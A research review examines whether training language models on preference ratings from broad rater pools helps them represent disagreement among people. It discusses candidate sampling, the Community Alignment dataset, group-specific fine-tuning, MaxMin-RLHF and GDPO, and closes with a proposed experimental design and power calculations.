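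Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, but the main analysis excludes those choices. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because the default usually gave people a second secular-rational or self-expression option, which would have skewed the scores. That is reasonable, but it leaves few choices per person. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, a typical American's score on each scale rests on about three choices. Someone who chose at random three times would miss the exact midpoint about three quarters of the time, so some of the spread among people is probably noise. The models' scores are less noisy because they average over all the prompts. The study therefore probably overstates how much more people vary than models do, though noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

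The results for sets of four answers matter more for training, because raters usually see at most four at once. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Each run is independent, so the model's most common answer keeps coming up. Suppose a model recommends banning phones at school in 90% of its answers, allowing them at breaks in 8% and having no rule in 2%. A set of four answers has about an 8% chance of including one that recommends no rule. If 20% of raters want no rule, fewer than 2% of all ratings can record that preference.

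Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to be added to a set that already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues do this by asking one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output. The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so repeating an answer would go against the instruction. The researchers then split the output into four candidates. For the dataset, they also told the model to make each response self-contained and to leave out phrases identifying whose perspective it represents.

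Here is how the two methods might handle an invented prompt, "Our school is reviewing its phone policy. What should I suggest?"

| Candidate | Ordinary sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A | A full ban, because phones distract pupils | A full ban, so that everyone can concentrate |
| B | A full ban, with lockers for the phones | Phones at breaks, so that pupils learn restraint |
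| C | A full ban, after a letter to parents | No rule, because families should decide |
| D | A full ban, starting next term | A vote among pupils and teachers |

A parent who wants no rule can choose C from the second set, but the first set offers only versions of the ban. The candidates don't need to match the town's percentages, because the raters' choices show those. Neither set includes a response that lays out all the positions, so a parent who would prefer one can't choose it. Developers who want to train for Overton pluralism would need to add that kind of candidate.

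With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional response, up from 15%, and 53% contained a survival response, up from 30%, although the instruction mentions neither type.

### What a model can learn from each kind of set

To find out whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses for each. Two sets came from Llama 3.3 70B, one through ordinary sampling and the other through negatively correlated sampling. The third contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who cared about a single value, such as tradition, and chose the response that best expressed it. The researchers broke ties at random.

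They used these choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The same judge then compared each adapted model with its original version on 608 new prompts. The table shows how often the adapted model won after supervised training and DPO, with the smaller model first. A win rate of 50% means the training had no overall effect on the value.

| Value the rater cared about | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
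|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary sampling fails to teach these preferences is a little strong, since win rates of 60% or more show some learning. But negatively correlated sampling has a large and consistent advantage. It beat the original PRISM responses in 31 of 32 comparisons across four ways of adapting the models, including showing them examples in a prompt. Sampling from 20 more models helped much less than giving one model a better instruction. However, the 21 models were general-purpose assistants. Peter and colleagues found that specialised models can preserve a broader range of proposals on climate change, so a pool that included some might do better.

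The simulated rater makes the negative result more convincing because GPT-4o was meant to express one value every time, which no real person does, and ordinary candidates still gave it little chance to do so. Using the same judge to label the data and score the models is less of a weakness here than in most studies because its errors affect all three kinds of candidates. The positive result is less certain, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested only these two scales. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when real raters with conflicting values share one training set.

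### The dataset

Community Alignment contains the choices of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The 15,000 people took part only in the survey. In each conversation's first turn, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
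| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The repeated ratings are probably the most useful addition for measuring disagreement. Researchers can see how people divide over the same four responses, or use the raters as a jury and compare different welfare functions, which PRISM rarely allows. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which may help separate people who reject a response's view from people who dislike its wording. However, a group of only ten raters may not include anyone who holds a minority view.

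The shared prompts also mostly avoid contentious subjects. Llama wrote them with instructions to avoid politics, physical health, misinformation and civil rights, so most are about topics such as travel, writing and career advice. Annotators could raise more contentious subjects in their own prompts, but those would rarely have several raters. The dataset therefore has the least evidence of how people disagree on contentious subjects, where disagreement matters most.

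The annotator pool isn't fully representative either. All the annotators needed some English, and people over 55 often struggled with the software. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets, totaling 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education or politics. In the American subset, people on the left outnumber people on the right by more than two to one.

### What the choices reveal

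In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its candidate responses differ, from the preferences its raters express. They automatically identified recurring differences between responses. PRISM's candidates differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's differed more in content and values, although annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to discuss their values. This is good evidence that Community Alignment's sampling method worked as intended.

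As a side effect, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators opposed sustainability, since most were politically in the centre or on the left. More likely, the subject was irrelevant to the prompts. A model told to express diverse values may bring up a value where it doesn't belong, and training on people's rejections could then teach another model to avoid the subject even where it is relevant. Candidate responses therefore need to be plausible as well as different from each other.

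Offering people more varied answers has not yet revealed large differences between individuals. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, annotators differed most over formatting. Most liked bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for each annotator's formatting preference improved predictions of their choices by at most 1.1%.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual differences of any kind by fitting a reward model with one part shared by everyone and another specific to each person. On English-language choices by 200 Community Alignment annotators, the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It didn't help even for people with more than 200 comparisons. The same method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial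 data, so it can work when differences are strong.

This result makes it less likely that better candidate answers are enough. If people's choices are this similar, replacing one set of raters with another might barely change the reward. Eldagla and colleagues caution that their method could miss weaker preferences or ones that their reward model represents differently. Group differences may also be easier to detect than individual ones, because pooling many people's choices reduces noise. Movva and colleagues found some preferences that varied with country, gender and politics.

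### Raters or candidates

Suppose a developer trains one model on ratings from a national sample and another on ratings from its staff, using ordinary candidates for both, and the two models get the same coverage score. The scores could match because the candidates were too alike, even if broad input can make a difference. If the no-rule answer appeared in only 8% of the candidate sets, the national sample had little opportunity to support it. Researchers should therefore check how often the candidates include the views in question before they attribute a null result to the raters, and they can do so before paying for any ratings.

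The opposite mistake is to credit the raters with an improvement that came from the candidate responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly three datasets favour responses that validate the user. They took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. They suggest that representative raters and more diverse sampling may help capture people's objections to inappropriate validation.

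However, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of the Community Alignment comparisons, so annotators often could not choose a more agreeable one. In the remaining comparisons, they preferred the more agreeable response about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. The similarity of the responses therefore explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from the raters, the prompts or the instructions, which also differed.

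Zhang and colleagues did not test whether training on Community Alignment's human choices improves coverage, steering or survey matching. Their training experiments used GPT-4o's choices on PRISM prompts, and they say the most meaningful validation will come from later work with the dataset. The closest attempt so far is probably *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which combined Community Alignment with other datasets and used DPO to train separate models on 49 values, with 4,000 pairs for each. It selected pairs in which one response clearly expressed the value more than the other, so it tested training on chosen values rather than on a broader group's choices. No published study seems to have trained two otherwise identical models, one on the choices of Community Alignment's annotators and the other on those of a narrower group, and compared them on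 any of the three kinds of pluralism.

Such a study might find little improvement in coverage even with excellent candidates, because ordinary training still combines everyone's choices into one reward.

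## Fine-tuning on ratings from different social groups

The most direct way to test whether the choice of raters matters is to train the same model on ratings from different groups and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did this with ratings from real people. They also varied how they combined conflicting ratings, which affected the toxicity of the models' responses more than the raters' gender did.

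### How people rated the responses

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses drawn at random from 1,761 prompt-response pairs on gender-related topics. The researchers took the prompts from existing tests of bias and harmful behaviour. They used an "uncensored" 7-billion-parameter model to write the responses because it lacked safety filtering. For some responses, they told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to promote equality. The responses therefore differed in viewpoint as well as tone, and some were abusive.

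Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotyped. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each of the five dimensions. Each response had about three raters on average, and they gave differing ratings about 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a similar man would have a 45% chance. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Country made no significant difference on any dimension.

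People also disagreed a lot within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, where 1 means raters agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. A model trained on women's ratings therefore still learns from people who disagree with each other.

As in PRISM, some of these gaps may come from how people use the scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking whether a group's higher scores go with more severe violations, and whether its scores separate severe cases from mild ones. A general habit of agreeing can't fully explain the gaps in Ali and colleagues' data, because Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity but not for toxicity or helpfulness.

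### Models trained on opposed groups

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. They compared women's ratings with men's, liberals' with conservatives', and white participants' with Black participants', using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and judged whether each was emotionally aware.

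Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware responses 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. All three differences were statistically significant when results were pooled across the seven models.

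This is good evidence that changing the raters can change a model's behaviour, even with the amount of data held constant. It is less certain that other people from the same groups would produce the same differences, because all seven models learned from the same small sets of ratings. The models' agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on one model. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five responses each they could supply at most 690 ratings per dimension.

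The direction of the differences also depends on the judge. If GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness much as liberals do, training on liberals' ratings would raise the score even if conservatives found the model trained on conservatives' ratings more emotionally aware. The researchers checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask people from the opposed groups to rate the trained models. The scores therefore can't show whether the model trained on a group's own ratings served that group better.

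Neither score measures how well a model represents disagreement. In the school-phone town, a polite argument for a ban and a polite summary of all three positions could both score zero for toxicity. A model that refused to discuss gender would do very well. The rated responses included different political viewpoints, so training on conservatives' ratings might have changed which viewpoints a model expressed, but these scores wouldn't show that. Wu and Bodhwani classify the study as steering towards subgroups and note that it doesn't test whether the models match the spread of opinion in any group.

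Another result from the study suggests that much of what the models learned was general politeness. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, and training on emotional awareness ratings raised it by 8.3. The difference was not statistically significant. All seven starting models were uncensored versions, so they had plenty of room to improve. Ordinary assistants have already learned to avoid abuse, so the choice of raters might have less effect on these measures with them.

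### Keeping every rating

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings but combined them in five ways. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The label counts are estimates based on the number of ratings and how each method works.

| Method | Labels left, approximately | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
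| Average the ratings for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. But keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels as majority vote and about 20 times as many as full consensus. The weak result for full consensus may largely reflect this lack of data. Training on 260 responses chosen at random would have shown how much the smaller dataset contributed.

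Majority vote may have done poorly because it works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters give a response 1, 2 and 5, each rating has one vote and the method picks one at random. The average, 2.7, rounds to 3 and uses all three ratings. Picking at random would also explain why majority vote did hardly better than using a single rater. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the poor result, because averaging leaves as many labels as majority vote and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

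Training on average ratings reduced the model's toxicity almost as much as training on every rating, so it is hard to attribute the reduction to preserving disagreement. An average of 3 could come from three people who all chose 3, or from people who chose 1, 3 and 5, and a model trained on averages can't tell these cases apart. The experiment is a good argument against discarding information before training, but it doesn't show that the trained models represented the disagreement in the ratings. DPO would in any case have merged conflicting ratings into one implicit reward.

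### Why the majority can win in a diverse pool

To see what this merging does, suppose a model can give two responses about school phones, one arguing for some kind of rule and the other for no rule. In the town, 80% of people prefer the first and 20% the second. The Bradley-Terry formula matches these percentages when the first response's reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Training then changes the odds of the two responses according to

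odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, and 0.1 is a common choice for DPO. The table shows how often the trained model would argue for no rule if it started out equally likely to give each response.

| Raters who prefer a rule and no rule | Reward gap | No-rule responses at β = 1 | No-rule responses at β = 0.1 |
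|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 1.39 | 20% | About one in a million |
| 60% and 40% | 0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |

With β at 0.1, the minority's response almost disappears even if 40% of the raters prefer it. With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, but only because it produced both responses equally often before training. If it had produced the response favoring a rule 90% of the time before training, it would produce the one favoring no rule only 2.7% of the time afterwards, although 20% of raters prefer that response.

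If a hundred parents from one street and a hundred people from a wide range of ages, religions and occupations both split 80 to 20, their ratings would train the same model.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, found a similar effect in a reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on both. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49%, no better than guessing, when the second group made up a third of the pool, and to 42% when it was outnumbered ten to one. Accuracy for the first group stayed between 67% and 73% throughout.

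They also proved, for a simplified kind of reward model, that when everyone shares one reward, a group's loss is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the pool and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If the group's share falls from a half to a tenth and nothing else changes, the minimum loss rises by 80%.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model to serve the least satisfied group. It doesn't require demographic data about the raters. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.

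Training the language model then follows the rule

maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, r_u is the reward for group u, and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

In a first test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF with GPT-2 produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. This case is easy because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas a response about phones in schools can't argue both for a ban and against any rule.

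The second test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. The table shows how often the trained models won. Group B is the minority in the last column.

| Pair | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, equal groups | One reward, ten A users per B user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
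| First | A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| | B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| | B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| | B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 points better for group B than the single reward trained on the lopsided pool, with no apparent loss for group A. However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers of users from each group, so the single reward trained on equal groups is the fairer comparison. Compared with that, MaxMin-RLHF did 8 points better for group B on the first pair and only 2 or 3 points better on the others. The test had just 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

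Balancing the groups raised group B's win rate by 7 to 8 points even with a single reward. This suggests that giving a neglected group more weight in the pool can produce a model that serves it better, which is encouraging for broad input. But the researchers created the differences between these users themselves, and the method sorted every user correctly within four rounds, which may not be possible with real people. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, found almost no stable differences between individual raters in Community Alignment. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute, and it proposes a less demanding alternative.

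Wu and Bodhwani warn that serving the worst-off group is also a different aim from representing disagreement. Suppose each camp in the two-response example gets a reward of 1 from its preferred response and 0 from the other. The worse-off camp's expected reward is highest when the model gives each response half the time. The model would then argue for having no rule in 50% of its responses, although only 20% of the town holds that view. If the model could also give a response that both camps found tolerable, the method might favour it. That response could be a fair summary of the arguments, which would help with Overton pluralism, or a bland, noncommittal reply.

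### Training to match the spread of opinion

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, designed a method for distributional pluralism called group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO). It splits a response into two steps. The model first states an opinion, which the researchers call a belief, and then writes text that supports it. In their notation, the probability of response y to query x is

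p(y | x) = Σ p(b | x) × p(y | b, x), taken over every belief b

Training has a separate objective for each step. The first moves the probabilities of the beliefs towards the group's real percentages. The second applies DPO to the text with the belief held fixed. In the school-phone town, the model would learn to begin with "full ban" 50% of the time, "phones at breaks" 30% and "no rule" 20%. It would learn to write for a ban from one set of comparisons and against any rule from another, so the two sets would no longer cancel out.

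Yao and colleagues tested this on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short dialogues. In the training data, the share of preferred responses that expressed each opinion matched a country's survey results. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' beliefs and those results. Both DPO and GDPO started from the supervised model.

| Model | Country | Supervised training | DPO | GDPO |
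|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| | Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| | South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia 2.8B | United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| | Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| | South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The DPO results are the most relevant to broad input. The training data reflected each country's opinions in the right proportions, as data from a representative rater pool is supposed to, yet DPO moved both models further from those opinions. The training method, rather than the data, caused this shift. During DPO training, the models increasingly favoured the rejected response over the chosen one when the chosen response expressed the least common opinion.

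GDPO's own scores need more caution. Its first objective trains the model to match the group's percentages, and Yao and colleagues found that this objective produced the closer match, while the second did not work alone. The distances also measure the belief the model states at the start, not the text that follows. GPT-4o judged that the text expressed the stated belief in only 47% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and country, so a user who read just the text might see a different spread of opinion from the one in the table. The models were small and old even in 2024, and larger ones would probably be more consistent.

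Yao and colleagues also tested the method on real text, training models on Amazon film reviews with star ratings as the beliefs. GDPO again came closest to the real distribution. Film reviews include ratings, but most preference data don't record the opinion behind a choice, so developers would have to infer it. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group.

### Broad pools against narrow ones

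A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained two otherwise identical models, one on ratings from a broad pool of people and the other on ratings from a narrow pool, and scored both for Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The 29 works that Wu and Bodhwani sorted by behaviour and reference population don't seem to include such a study. Ali and colleagues compared narrow pools with each other, such as liberals with conservatives, but not with a mixed pool of the same size.

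Neither of the two closest experiments both varied whose ratings the models were trained on and tested how well the models represent disagreement. Sana and colleagues trained models on ratings from differently composed groups in PRISM, but scored them on how well they followed principles that most people agree on. Huang and colleagues tested their models against the opinions of different political groups, but they varied the source of the written rules and kept the helpfulness ratings the same.

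Existing commercial models can't show whether training on ratings from a broader public helps models represent disagreement, because outsiders rarely know who rated the models' responses. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, reports that since 2022 developers of major models have published almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds or training. It recommends choosing raters who reflect the target population and releasing each person's ratings separately. With such data, researchers could at least build training sets of equal size from broad and narrow groups of raters in the same collection.

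## How to test whether broad input made the difference

Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested whether methods for broadening input improve representation. They name MaxMin-RLHF, Modular Pluralism and Collective Constitutional AI, and say that only Modular Pluralism was tested directly. Even that test did not involve asking people whether a response represented their own view. The criticism is slightly unfair to Collective Constitutional AI, since Huang and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of political groups, but it is fair with respect to Overton pluralism.

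### What each study varied

The table compares the main studies. "None" in the fifth column means that the researchers scored something other than the three kinds of pluralism.

| Study | Input that varied | Model trained? | Held fixed | Pluralism scored | Reference population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues (survey matching) | None; models before and after alignment | Yes, by developers | Base model, in most cases | Distributional | Publics of the US, Japan and Germany |
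| Huang and colleagues | Source of the written rules | Yes, once per constitution | Everything except the constitution | Distributional | Americans, by political group |
| PRISM's sampling experiment | Who chose among finished models | No | The 21 models | None; ratings | British and American participants |
| Sana and colleagues | Who supplied the ratings | Yes | Base models and training method | None; agreement with public principles | Americans, through their constitution |
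| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | None; eight existing models | No | Questions and participants | Overton | Americans |
| Modular Pluralism | Text from different communities | Yes, the community models | Main model | All three | Lists of values; US groups; several countries |
| *PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues | Whether and how a model learned from ratings | Yes | Base model, apart from some prompted versions | None; preferences | People who had supplied the ratings |
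| Zhang and colleagues | Source of the candidate responses | Yes | Prompts and simulated rater | None; expression of one value | None; GPT-4o |
| Ali and colleagues | Which social group supplied the ratings | Yes, seven base models | Prompts, responses and number of ratings | None; toxicity and emotional awareness | None; GPT-4o-mini |
| Yao and colleagues | None; training method | Yes | Preference data based on surveys | Distributional | Publics of the US, Pakistan and South Africa |

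The easiest next step would probably be to score the existing models from Ali and colleagues and from Sana and colleagues for coverage. This would work better for Ali and colleagues' models. Sana and colleagues used PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters also changed the questions in the training data.

Huang et al. scored a form of pluralism but varied the rules, not the raters. Sorensen et al. and Poole-Dayan et al. used suitable measures and real reference populations but couldn't attribute any score to a particular rater pool. PRISM's experiment didn't train any models, and *PRISM-X* didn't include a model trained on a narrow pool.

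The studies by Zhang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues suggest that an experiment that changed only the raters might find no difference, because similar candidate responses or ordinary DPO could hide the effect.

### Crossing raters with training methods

To deal with this problem, researchers could train four models from the same base, using two rater pools and two training methods. Pooled training would fit one reward to everyone's choices. Disagreement-preserving training would keep different preferences apart, for instance with a separate reward model for each group or with Yao and colleagues' method. These invented coverage scores show what the design could reveal:

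| | Pooled training | Disagreement-preserving training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pool | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Broad pool | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Here broad input adds 0.01 with pooled training and 0.08 with disagreement-preserving training, so it helps mainly when the training method preserves disagreement. A developer who changed the input and the training method at once would see coverage rise from 0.40 to 0.50 and might attribute the whole increase to the public's ratings.

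Some methods that learn from individual differences would not suit this experiment. The personalised model in *PRISM-X*, for example, uses one generic code for anyone it wasn't trained on, so new raters' judgments would provide little evidence of how well it had learned individual preferences.

The two pools should have the same number of people and the same number of ratings per person, and everyone should judge the same responses to the same prompts. PRISM can't provide this, but Community Alignment has some prompts with at least ten raters each, which might be enough for a pilot. The full experiment would need new ratings on contentious subjects. The candidate responses should cover each of the main views, and at least one should set out all of them.

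Other technical choices also have to stay fixed, because they can affect the results more than the choice of raters does. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity scores by 0.035. Using a five-point rating scale instead of a binary one lowered them by 0.044, although the binary version also had less data because it dropped the neutral ratings. DPO lowered them by 0.139 more than GRPO, a method that generates several responses and reinforces the better ones.

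Quality checks could also make the pools less comparable. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving answers that looked careless. If such checks removed more people from one social group than another, a pool that was broad at recruitment could be narrower by training. Researchers should apply the same checks to both pools and report whom they excluded.

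Huang and colleagues suggest that tailoring the training prompts to the public constitution might have been better. That could help a model learn the public's rules, but if each model had its own prompts, no one could tell whether the rules or the prompts caused a difference between the models. Training both models on the combined set of prompts would avoid this problem.

The design can also be adapted for constitutions. Huang and colleagues mention that, instead of applying their cut-off, training could keep every public statement and draw the ones with more consensus more often. This would preserve a little of the disagreement. The statements' consensus scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, so if the chance of drawing a statement were proportional to its score, training would use the most widely accepted one 24 times as often as the most divisive one.

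Researchers should train each of the four models several times with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training data. They should also repeat the training with new people in each pool. Changing only the seed shows how much the training process varies, but any one pool might contain unusual people, whose ratings would affect every run. It would also be better to use several kinds of narrow pool, since a result that holds for Anthropic's staff might not hold for retired teachers.

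Finally, the comparison should include a version of the narrow-input model that is instructed to present several perspectives. This would test whether a developer could get the same coverage without consulting anyone.

### What to measure

No single outcome would be enough, since the three kinds of pluralism require different behaviour. Four measurements seem essential:

- **Coverage and validity.** Researchers should score responses to the plain question, and report validity beside both plain and weighted coverage.
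- **Steering fidelity.** Researchers should report how far the steered answers still are from the group's, as well as how much steering improved them.
- **Survey distance by subgroup.** Researchers should use sampled answers, and compare them with each group's as well as the whole population's. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of respondents in each group and the uncertainty, since a small group's survey percentages are themselves estimates.
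- **Ratings from held-out raters.** New people should compare the models' responses blind, and say separately which response they prefer and which represents their view better.

Studies should report refusal rates, response length and scores on tests of general ability alongside these results. Without refusal rates, a study could leave open the same question as Collective Constitutional AI. General ability matters because people may prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes, regardless of who trained it. For example, Huang and colleagues' tests of knowledge and mathematics make it unlikely that a difference in ability explains their other results.

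Length is more difficult to account for because it can raise both coverage and people's ratings, but explaining four positions takes more words than explaining one. Adjusting for length statistically could therefore remove part of a real improvement. It would be safer to report the unadjusted results and then repeat the test with the same word limit for every model. If the broad-input model's lead disappears under the limit, it probably came from writing more.

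### Why one score would mislead

If we average these outcomes into one score, the models' ranking could depend entirely on the weights. Suppose the broad-input model has a coverage of 0.46 and the narrow-input model 0.40. On survey matching, measured as one minus the distance from public opinion, the broad-input model scores 0.55 and the narrow-input model 0.60. With equal weights, the broad-input model scores higher overall, by 0.505 to 0.500. If survey matching counts for more than about 55% of the total, the narrow-input model scores higher.

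Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict, so a model is likely to improve on one and get worse on the other. The combined score would then hardly change, even though users would notice a large difference. The scales are not comparable either. A 0.05 increase in coverage and a 0.05 decrease in Jensen-Shannon distance are both improvements, but there is no reason to think they are equally valuable.

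In *Coordinates of Capability*, a paper about evaluation in general, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose separately measuring how much a model's answers change with the wording of a question, what position the answers take and how wide a range they cover. A model whose answers change with the wording might seem to represent many views when it is only inconsistent. Researchers could check for this by asking each question in several ways and scoring each response separately.

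Combining groups also requires choosing weights. As Wu and Bodhwani explain, an average over all observations favours the groups with the most data, an average over groups gives a small group the same influence as a large one, and reporting only the worst-served group ignores changes in the others. With equal weights, the score also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups. In the school-phone town, a response that covers only the case for a ban has a coverage of 1/3. If the clustering divides supporters of the ban into those who want lockers and those who don't, and both groups feel represented, the same response scores 2/4.

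Even people's preferences are hard to reduce to one number. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues recorded ratings, rankings, how much participants would pay for each model, and behaviour such as which model they spoke to first. Ratings and willingness to pay identified the same best model 72% of the time, but stated preferences and behaviour did so only about 30 to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from random choices among four models.

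A developer who has to choose one model will still need to weigh the outcomes against each other. The developer should publish the weight it gives each outcome before seeing the results, explain those weights, and show how much they would have to change to reverse the decision.

### How many questions the test needs

A study with too few questions could easily miss a real improvement. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. When two models answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is approximately

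n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / d]²

where d is the average gap in coverage that researchers want to detect and s is the standard deviation of the gap from question to question. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

Suppose s is 0.3. With OvertonBench's 60 questions, the smallest gap a study could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.3 / √60, or about 0.11. Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 280 questions.

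The 0.3 is an assumption, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues published results for each of their 15 political questions, which allow a rough check. The gap between o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for plain coverage and 0.28 for weighted coverage. The figures for DeepSeek's two models, which share a base, are similar, at 0.18 and 0.26. The table shows the effect of different values.

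| Standard deviation of the gap | Smallest detectable gap, 15 questions | Smallest detectable gap, 60 questions | Questions needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 | About 100 |
| 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | About 250 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.11 | About 280 |

So a standard deviation of 0.3 may be too pessimistic for plain coverage, but it is sensible for planning. The estimate of 0.18 comes from only 15 questions, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.28.

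The best and worst of OvertonBench's eight models differed by only 0.07 in plain coverage. Two versions of one model would probably differ less, so expecting a gap of even 0.05 might be optimistic. A null result from 60 questions would therefore be very weak evidence that broad input made no difference.

To test whether broad input helps more with one training method than with the other, researchers have to compare two gaps, each with its own noise. If the noise is independent, this takes twice as many questions as measuring one gap, or about 560 to detect a difference of 0.05. Testing four outcomes at the 5% level also gives up to about a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Dividing the significance level by four would fix this, but detecting a single gap of 0.05 would then take about 400 questions instead of 280. Researchers could avoid that increase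 by naming one main outcome in advance.

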